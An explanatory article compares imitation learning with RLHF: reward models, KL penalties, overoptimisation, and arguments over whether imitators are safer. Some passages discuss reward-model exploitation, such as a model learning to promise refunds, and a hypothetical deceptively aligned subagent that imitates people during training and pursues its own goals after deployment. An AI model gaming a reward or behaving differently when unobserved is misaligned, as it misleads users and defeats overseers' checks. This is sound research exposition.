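# Exploitable reward models: how optimising human preferences differs from imitating human answers

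## How language models learn from demonstrations and from preferences

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers have two main ways of training one to answer as an assistant. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect good answers, called demonstrations, usually from people, and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many assistants have been trained with both methods, starting with imitation. The reward model predicts human judgement imperfectly, and most of the argument about RLHF concerns what happens when the language model is trained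 hard enough to exploit the reward model's errors.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes answers from one small model before and after reinforcement learning. One of the questions was why adults don't roll off the bed. After imitation alone, the model, a version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion parameters, answered in one sentence that adults have developed the muscle memory to keep their bodies still during sleep. After reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human comparisons, it gave seven sentences. The longer answer still mentioned muscle control, but said it helps people "remain upright while sleeping". It added discomfort, the danger of injury, a preference for staying in one position, medical conditions that cause movement at night, and medication for those conditions, then concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

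That answer is longer and probably worse. On another question, about which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the imitation-trained model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After reinforcement learning, the same model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and added a paragraph of partly muddled explanation. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or part of one). Two samples are too few to settle the disagreement, but they illustrate it fairly.

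### Imitation

Both kinds of training start from a pretrained model, a network trained to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. This model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the assistant model InstructGPT, gives an example. The prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence with the word in it. GPT-3, the pretrained model, produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request, which is a sensible way to continue a page from a workbook. A contractor who got the same prompt wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity."

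Imitation trains the network on the contractor's sentence. Write x for the prompt, y for the demonstration, and π for the policy, meaning the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. The loss is

loss = −log π(y | x) = −(sum over the tokens of y) log π(token | x and the earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the total, which is the same as making the demonstration more probable. The average over many demonstrations is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's distribution over answers equals that of the people who wrote the demonstrations.

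A model that perfectly imitated people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as a perfect imitator of the general public would. They therefore choose whom the model imitates. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and assembled about 13,000 prompts for training on demonstrations.

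They also found that the imitation loss did not fully track how highly people rated the answers. They trained on the demonstrations for sixteen passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations was getting worse after the first pass, but further passes kept raising people's ratings. They chose the final imitation-trained model by its score from a reward model.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

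Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. RLHF therefore collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

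The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of three points gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the labelers made. For each pair, the loss is −log P(preferred answer beats the other), so fitting the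 model is a logistic regression on differences between scores.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 means only that an answer is better than one that scored 1 on the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. People also make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, whereas the formula implies that they almost never choose wrongly when the gap in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these mistakes by assuming that one response in ten was random.

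Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of some of these labelers predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and other labelers' choices with 70% accuracy. A reward model therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, though this result applies to answers of the kind the labelers had been comparing.

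### Sampling, scoring and the penalty on change

The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no human answers. The policy samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then samples again, from a slightly different distribution. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. A common choice in 2026 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

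Left alone, this loop will chase whatever the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift far from the imitation-trained model and exploit weaknesses in the score. The standard precaution is a penalty on distance from the starting model, which is usually the imitation-trained one. For each prompt, training then maximises

(average of r over the policy's answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

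where π₀ is the starting model, β is the penalty weight, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = (sum over answers y) π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers and that the starting model gives each of them half the time. The penalty for moving to 90/10 is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is not symmetric, since it is 0.51 nats for a move from 90/10 to 50/50. If the policy puts all the probability on one answer, the penalty is the logarithm of one over that answer's starting probability. This is 0.69 nats for an answer that the starting model gave half the time and 13.8 nats for one it gave once in a million tries. The penalty is therefore largest for policies that favour answers the starting model rarely gave. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty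 is needed because it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which takes only a few lines to derive. Define a new distribution

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(q(y) / π₀(y)) + β × log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

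β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. So the objective is highest when π equals q.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the two answers from the earlier example start at 50/50 and have rewards of 2 and 1. With β at 1, the optimum is 73/27. This matches the Bradley–Terry example because, from an even start, the policy then gives each answer as often as people would prefer it. With β at about 0.46, the optimum is 90/10, and at 0.1 the higher-scoring answer is about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

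Because the starting probability is multiplied, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its score. Because the multiplier is exponential, one large error in the reward model can give a rare answer almost all the probability. Suppose the starting model gives an answer once in a million tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above all the others. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is exp(20), about 485 million, and at the optimum this answer has more than 99% of the probability.

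Real training runs stop well short of that. Singhal and colleagues set their penalty weight at 0.04, at which a one-point advantage would multiply an answer's probability by about 72 billion. Their runs typically lasted 150 to 200 steps, and on the question-answering task the average reward rose by less than one point. Training also can't reinforce a rare answer until it appears among the samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the whole process as redistributing probability within what the starting model already covers. The formula is best read as showing the direction in which training pushes the model, and a finished model may be far from the point it describes.

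Best-of-n sampling uses preferences without this loop and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The model draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Each answer takes n times the computation, and the method typically moves the distribution less far in KL than PPO does, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Singhal and colleagues ran a crude version in which they drew eight answers and kept the longest, which raised the average length from 100 tokens to 141 without any training.

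Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exponential formula so that the policy's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO then trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

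### The two updates side by side

Leaving out the penalty, the step that each method takes on a single answer looks like this:

imitation: ∇ log π(y | x), with y from a fixed set of demonstrations

reinforcement learning: (r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x), with y sampled from π itself

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to change the network's weights to make answer y more probable. The baseline b can be, for example, the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

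Imitation always adjusts the model to make the demonstrated answer y more probable, and y always comes from outside the model. No demonstration shows that a particular answer is bad. Other answers lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one, and which of them lose most depends on how the network generalises. In reinforcement learning, the bracketed term is negative when an answer scores below the baseline, so that answer becomes less probable. Because the model generates these answers itself, the training addresses faults that this model actually has.

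*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes how imitation training made the models prone to repeating the same text in a loop. A short round of preference optimisation cut the average rate of looping from 13.8% to 1.2%. Although this was not full reinforcement learning against a reward model, it also relied on comparisons between better and worse answers.

The drawback is that a reward model learns from one population of answers and then has to score another, because the policy changes as it is optimised. Imitation training doesn't have this problem, since a demonstration is as good at the end of training as at the start. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between answers from imitation-trained models, but the model they were optimising moved further from those answers with every update. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues,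 the answers to web questions before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. Accuracy of 72% on the old kind of answer is therefore rather weak evidence of accuracy on the new kind.

The reward model's errors also don't cancel out. The policy learns to give underrated good answers less often and overrated bad answers more often, so both kinds of error make its output worse. Fresh comparisons help limit this damage. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting human judgements on the agent's current behaviour throughout training kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the comparison and optimisation stages indefinitely, each time with the latest policy.

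The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In his version, a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality that the score should track. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point at which the true reward stops rising or begins to fall.

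Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model gets better at the proxy even on new prompts, but its higher scores no longer mean that it is doing better at the goal. Testing on held-out prompts will not reveal this problem if the same reward model scores the answers.

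### From Atari games to post-training in 2026

The method was used on Atari games and simulated robots before it was used on language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. They had people compare video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained agents on the rewards it predicted. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 applied the method to text, first to continue passages in a given style and then to write summaries. In 2022, a year before DPO, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's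 customers were sending. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, now often includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program supplies the score instead of a learned model, for example by checking whether code passes its tests or whether a final number matches the correct answer. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that models learn form from imitation, taste from preference tuning against a learned judge, and judgement from verifiable rewards scored by a program. *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning tasks.

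Developers combine training methods according to what they can check. The *Jais 3* models went through imitation, then a short round of preference training against looping, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in five domains, including mathematics, code and Arabic grammatical analysis. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without learned rewards. A program could unambiguously check the answers to every prompt in the data, and the developers did not want noise from a reward model to dominate the training signal. No such check exists for open-ended quality, so developers still use learned rewards there. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses GRPO with a publicly available reward model for this purpose rather than DPO, because the reward model then scores the policy's own current answers. Some developers use an intermediate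 approach in which another language model checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. *PaperGym* notes that a policy can exploit the blind spots of that kind of grader too.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the optimisation stage. Some think imitation is safer, because a model that only learns to reproduce human answers has no score to exploit. Others think optimising human preferences is worth its risks, because people can recognise better answers than they can write, and developers can limit the exploitation. Still others hold that the two methods differ less than they seem, since the optimum of the penalised objective is the imitation-trained model with its answers reweighted, and anyone who selects which demonstrations to imitate is already optimising for a preference.

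## The view that imitation is safer than optimising a reward

The simplest argument for this view is that an imitator will not deliberately do anything its demonstrator would not do, whereas a model trained to score highly may find a creative and harmful way to score. If a company trains a model to answer customer complaints by imitating its best staff, the model will write roughly what they would write. If the company trains it on customers' ratings instead, the model may start promising refunds that the company will never pay. No employee made such promises, but training reinforces them because they score well.

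Imitators make mistakes, some of which may be harmful, so the argument depends on the word "deliberately". In reinforcement learning, a mistake that fools the reward model becomes more common, whereas nothing in imitation training makes a mistake more likely because of what it achieves.

Imitation training also penalises a model only slightly for occasionally giving answers that no person would give. The cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus KL(H ‖ M), where H is the distribution of people's answers and M is the model's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) points out that this measures whether the model gives enough probability to everything people say, but not whether it also says things people would not. Suppose the model gives 1% of its probability to an answer that no person would give, and divides the other 99% in the same proportions as people do. The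 loss rises by log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, yet over a million prompts the model would give about ten thousand such answers. The claim that an imitator never does what its demonstrator would not is therefore strictly true only of a perfect imitator.

RLHF is closer to minimising the opposite measure, KL(M ‖ H), if people's approval of an answer stands in for how likely they would be to give it. KL(M ‖ H) would be infinite in this example. Hubinger and colleagues prefer prediction overall but count this as a possible point in favour of RLHF.

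### Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the idea to advanced imitators and to one outcome, human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
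4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause extinction.

The premise about history is weaker than it looks, because nobody has yet had the means to take total control. History therefore doesn't show what people would do with those means, which an advanced imitator might have. The argument then depends mostly on the premise about extinction, which is more convincing because even a tyrant generally wants living subjects. As a result, the argument is better at ruling out extinction than tyranny, and it doesn't address lesser harms such as fraud.

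Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an imitator would still become dangerous. They restate each one in numbered steps, because most of the originals are informal posts. In most of the arguments, some process inside the imitator takes over its behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the Attention Director Argument in 2008. He argued that good prediction requires choices about what to think about, and that a process making those choices to improve accuracy might do best by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that these choices have only ever affected the computation around them. The simplest account of their effects covers only that computation, so the process would have no reason to plan for the outside world.

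Paul Christiano put forward the Cartesian Demon Argument in 2016 as a possibility, without claiming it was likely. In this argument, a predictor might give significant probability to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" at a well-chosen moment. The reply is that a hypothesis without such beings explains the same data more simply.

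In the Simplicity of Optimality Argument (2019), David Krueger argues that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the optimal version. But no human has ever taken over the world just to make sure of X, and a capable predictor can distinguish the two rules. In the Character Destiny Argument, implicit in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a model of human text treats its situation as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author it imitates wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so the story would contain no working plan.

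### Planners and deceivers inside an imitator

The Rational Subroutine Argument, from a 2023 comment by Yudkowsky, is harder to dismiss. If a model can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, the ability to plan exists somewhere inside the model. That planner will probably discover that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its goals, so it will do that.

Cohen and Hutter object that this confuses two kinds of planning. People plan fairly well and a bit lazily, so predicting them requires that kind of planning, not the kind that would use every resource in reach. They also object that a planner does nothing until something carries out its plan. It takes in a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The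 planner can return the right keystrokes, but no computers are made unless something carries them out.

This is a good answer to the worry about a hidden planner that acts on its own account. It is less reassuring when a developer has connected the model to an email account, because the system then acts on the output. Safety then depends on whether the output is a plan that a person would make, and so on how well the model imitates people.

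The Deceptive Alignment Argument adapts *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. The argument compares two networks that fit the training data equally well. One simulates what a person would do and outputs the result. The other contains a subagent, a process with its own goals, which knows that it is in training and that training would change its weights if it predicted badly. The subagent therefore imitates people well until developers deploy the model, and then pursues its own goals.

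Cohen and Hutter first reply that an imitator's subagent would not naturally come to hold these beliefs. The subagent exists only because it helps the network predict, and it can do that while treating the world as ending when the current computation ends. Its task does not require it to identify with a machine that will still exist after the next update.

Their other reply is that training would tend to remove the subagent from the weights. Since the network imitates people well, some part of it must be computing what a person would do. During training, the subagent only lets that answer through, which they argue takes no intelligence. It would therefore tend to be replaced by something that always approves, or its weights would be put to better use. The subagent couldn't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve the answer, and that isn't enough to keep a large number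 of weights from changing. They expect the subagent to decay even if it shares its weights with the part that imitates, just as a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music will gradually lose its ability to recognise music if its later training contains only pictures.

They say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how developers build future networks. The reply about beliefs is also open to challenge. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a good enough predictor will eventually understand its own situation, because this helps it predict machine learning papers and the behaviour of AI labs, for example. Cohen and Hutter would distinguish knowing about the outside world from treating one's own outputs as actions in it. Both sides argue from how they expect gradient descent to behave, and an experiment on a capable pure imitator would be better evidence than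 either argument.

### A guarantee for an idealised imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a mathematical guarantee for a different kind of imitator, which keeps many candidate models of its demonstrator and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. The imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking the demonstrator what to do.

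Suppose there are two leading candidates and three possible actions:

| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the files | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | 0.2 |

If either candidate is the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The theorem can therefore cap the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer as it learns.

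The guarantee requires the true model to be among the leading candidates. In an online discussion of the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant said the crucial quantity is the probability of treacherous models relative to the correct one. If this ratio is high, the imitator must consult a great many candidates to be safe, and they will often disagree.

No leading language model works like this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of them as reinforcement learning agents that are penalised for departing from a purely predictive starting model. The paper also leaves open how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently enough to be practical. Ordinary imitation training produces a single network, with no other candidates to compare its predictions against and no built-in mechanism for asking for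 help.

### Predicting people without reward training

Hubinger and colleagues start from the pretrained model, which developers already have, and treat it as a predictor of the text that the world produces. A prompt then works like an observation, and the model predicts what would come next in a world where someone had made that observation. They propose choosing prompts carefully so that the model predicts people doing difficult and useful work in a world without powerful AI.

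They tried a small version on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began its article by writing that there is unfortunately no single solution, which is how most such articles would begin. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it claimed to have a full solution and began presenting one. The example shows how much the presumed author affects what the model writes, though GPT-3.5 had already been through RLHF, and its claim doesn't mean that it had a solution.

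Predicting people is more attractive than plain imitation because a predictor may be able to describe people it has never seen, such as a researcher a year into a project that nobody has started. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it copies. A predictor of people is still limited to what some conceivable person could do.

Their main safety argument is about simplicity. Any capable network needs a detailed model of the world, so what distinguishes an honest network from a deceptive one is the length of the description of its goal. A deceptive network can have the simplest long-term goal available, because it can work out during training what its trainers want. Its advantage in simplicity is therefore

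(length of the intended goal) − (length of the simplest long-term goal)

The first term is large for "satisfy human preferences", because people's preferences are complicated even for something that knows all the facts. It is small for "predict the next token", so deception saves little complexity there. However, a predictor must also specify which stream of data it is predicting, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that a deceptive network could avoid doing so.

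They argue that it is very hard to know what kind of model RLHF has produced. It may still be a predictor, now predicting text that earns a high reward, or it may be an agent that pursues reward and is possibly deceptive. They consider the first possibility plausible but uncertain.

Hubinger and colleagues' own proposal has a serious weakness, because the model may predict an AI instead of a person. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." Asking for better work makes this more likely. Suppose that one text in a thousand comes from an AI, and that an AI is ten thousand times as likely as a person to write something as good as the prompt calls for. The odds are then about ten to one that the author is an AI. If the predicted author is a malign superintelligence, even a rough prediction of its writing could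 be dangerous. They suggest prompts that make powerful AI less likely in the predicted world, but a prompt can only provide evidence about that world and can't determine what is true in it.

Critics question whether a model loses any safety property when it moves from predicting web text to predicting demonstrators chosen by a lab, since both are prediction and the demonstrators are safer to predict. Some defenders of pretrained models reply that a prompt leaves the model's picture of the world unchanged, whereas further training alters it. A model trained on polite conversations has to predict a nicer version of this world, and that change may affect its other behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.

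That is possible, but it doesn't identify a particular danger. Hubinger and colleagues mostly agree with the critics. They expect supervised fine-tuning to be basically fine because it continues pretraining with more data. They become concerned when the data no longer represent anything in the world, for example when a developer trains a model on its own highest-scoring outputs. They regard that as essentially reinforcement learning, even though the training step looks like imitation.

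### Inhuman abilities and human faults

Predicting what people write can require abilities they don't have. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines predicting the next word of everything on the internet, including a list where each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Someone who picks 89 and 97 needs one multiplication to write "8,633, 89, 97". A predictor that has seen only 8,633 has to factor it to predict the rest, and with large enough primes nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a network that learned to do it thought like a human.

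For safety, human-looking output is weak evidence of a human-like process, so the model may behave differently in situations unlike its training data. But training a model on a hard task doesn't guarantee that it masters the task. A network that can't factor the number spreads its probability over many guesses and incurs a higher loss. A reply under *GPTs are predictors not imitators* defends the word "simulator" for models trained to predict, since sampling from them repeatedly can play out the processes they have learned. On that view, the model can work in an inhuman way while the writer it simulates is an ordinary person. Cohen and Hutter's point about planners also applies here, since an ability inside the model does nothing until something directs it at a goal.

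Imitation doesn't reliably keep a model's abilities at human level either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on nearly all written text, not just one person's. Such a model can combine more knowledge than any individual has, work faster, run large searches with software tools, and perhaps copy itself. A thousand fast copies of a well-meaning person might be safe, but they would have powers that no demonstrator has had to handle responsibly.

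The copies would also have the person's faults, though those who favour imitation can reply that these faults are familiar and can be reduced by choosing demonstrators carefully. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepts that a good enough imitation of aligned human behaviour should itself be aligned. But the demonstrators have to be experts at the task, whereas non-experts can often judge the results, and even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it copies. The paper therefore expects other methods to outcompete imitation in the longer term, and suggests using imitation-trained agents as research assistants to help make those methods safe.

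## The view that optimising human preferences is worth its risks

People can often recognise an answer that is better than any they would have written, so a model trained on their judgements can learn to write better answers than they do. There is no particular reason to expect this of a model trained to copy their answers. Those who favour optimising preferences also argue that imitation has its own failures, and that developers will control the exploitation of reward models better by studying it than by avoiding preference optimisation.

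### Summaries and instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries. They trained several models to imitate those summaries. They then trained two of the models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, further with PPO, using reward models fitted to human comparisons of summaries (about 65,000 in the final dataset). Labelers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summary to the post writer's 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

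The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which could partly explain why labelers preferred them. With length controlled, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, about five points less than without the control. Length explained about a third of this model's lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size. This model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had not trained on any itself.

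Stiennon and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the imitation loss, which doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as an unexpected synonym. On pairs of summaries from a feedback-trained model, an imitation-trained model's probabilities predicted which summary people preferred no better than chance, while the reward models predicted it correctly 62% of the time.

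Beating the demonstrators is less impressive than it sounds, because they were Reddit users summarising their own posts, not professional editors. Stiennon and colleagues say comparisons were so expensive to collect that they couldn't also collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their result shows that optimising human preferences works better than imitating ordinary writing, but not how well imitation would have done if the same money had been spent on good writers.

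InstructGPT is a better test in this respect, since Ouyang and colleagues paid screened contractors to write the demonstrations. They trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and had labelers compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples meant to make it follow instructions. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

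GPT-3 had not been trained to imitate demonstrations, so the more relevant comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model that had. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time in that comparison, and a separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. However, InstructGPT was trained on both the demonstrations and the labelers' rankings, while the other model was trained only on the demonstrations. The researchers also used human preference both to train InstructGPT and to measure its success, so a flaw that labelers overlook would not have counted against it.

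### How an imitator's mistakes can compound

Researchers working on robots and self-driving cars knew of another problem with imitation. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of steering back from the verge. A car trained to copy the driver will sooner or later make a small error, reach a position the recordings don't cover, and make a larger error there.

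Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this mathematically in 2010. Suppose that an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that its demonstrator would have reached, and that after its first mistake it never recovers. A mistake at the first of T steps then spoils all T, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

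ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the length. With ε at one in a thousand, an imitator spoils about 5 steps out of 100 on average, but about 19 out of 200.

In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon described a remedy in which the learner acts, the demonstrator shows what the right action would have been in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. If each mistake then does only a bounded amount of damage before the learner recovers, the total grows only in proportion to T. When recovery is immediate, the expected damage in the example is 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

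A language model conditions each token on the ones it has already written, so it can get into the same kind of trouble. The looping that the developers of *Jais 3* reduced with a round of preference optimisation looks like an example, since people rarely demonstrate how to stop repeating oneself. Stiennon and colleagues expected human feedback to be especially useful for long texts for this reason. But Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, including Bagnell, doubt in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the standard argument applies to language models. A car can steer back into its lane, but a language model can only add tokens and would seem to need some way of backtracking. It can at least write that the previous line was wrong and redo the step, and training can encourage this kind of recovery.

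The 2011 remedy for compounding error required training on the learner's own behaviour but used no reward. A person could provide that training by rewriting the model's answers from the point where they went wrong. Compounding error is therefore a good argument against using a fixed set of demonstrations, but a weaker argument for using a learned reward.

### Teaching a model to make things up

Imitation also causes problems when the demonstrator knows something that the model doesn't. John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, made this argument in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, and Goldberg (2023) explained it in more detail. In one example, reported by The Decoder, the demonstrations include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer "Solo".

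If the model learned about the film in pretraining, this demonstration teaches it to say what it knows. If it didn't, it may memorise the answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, as developers hope it will from other demonstrations, and learn to answer questions about unfamiliar films with a plausible title. The person who wrote the answer can't tell which will happen, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. Demonstrations of "I don't know" have the opposite fault of training the model to withhold answers it knows. Goldberg points out that copying another model's answers has both faults, because the two models know different facts.

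Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. A guess that has probability p of being right earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

so guessing pays only when p is above 75%, and the model does best by answering when it has good reason to be confident. If wrong answers earned 0 as well, guessing would never do worse than admitting ignorance, and training would encourage it. The cure is thus in the choice of scores, and it requires a grader who can recognise a fabrication. Goldberg adds that a model which never says "I don't know" gives training nothing to reinforce, so developers may have to demonstrate it first.

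*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the argument from facts to actions. An imitator that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator just as rarely, then carry on as confidently as if it had got the sum right. It will also ask for missing information only as often as someone who already had it. Nothing alerts the developer to these errors. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* still does not recommend reinforcement learning outright, because a reward that encourages calibration can be exploited in other ways.

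Goldberg says that his argument "provably holds", which is too strong. A developer can test the model before writing the demonstrations, and demonstrate "I don't know" only on the questions it gets wrong. This is still imitation, although someone has to check the model's answers. The best-known figures on fabrication don't settle the question either. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising a given text, against 41% for GPT-3. But the prompts for those tasks contain everything the model needs, so the result is little evidence of how it handles gaps in its knowledge, and GPT-3 is again the wrong baseline for a comparison with imitation.

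### Why train through a reward model at all

Once a developer has collected comparisons, DPO can train the policy on them directly. Training through a reward model usually gives better results, even though a reward model fitted to the same comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons themselves. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, because the reward model labels them. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain the difference in results.

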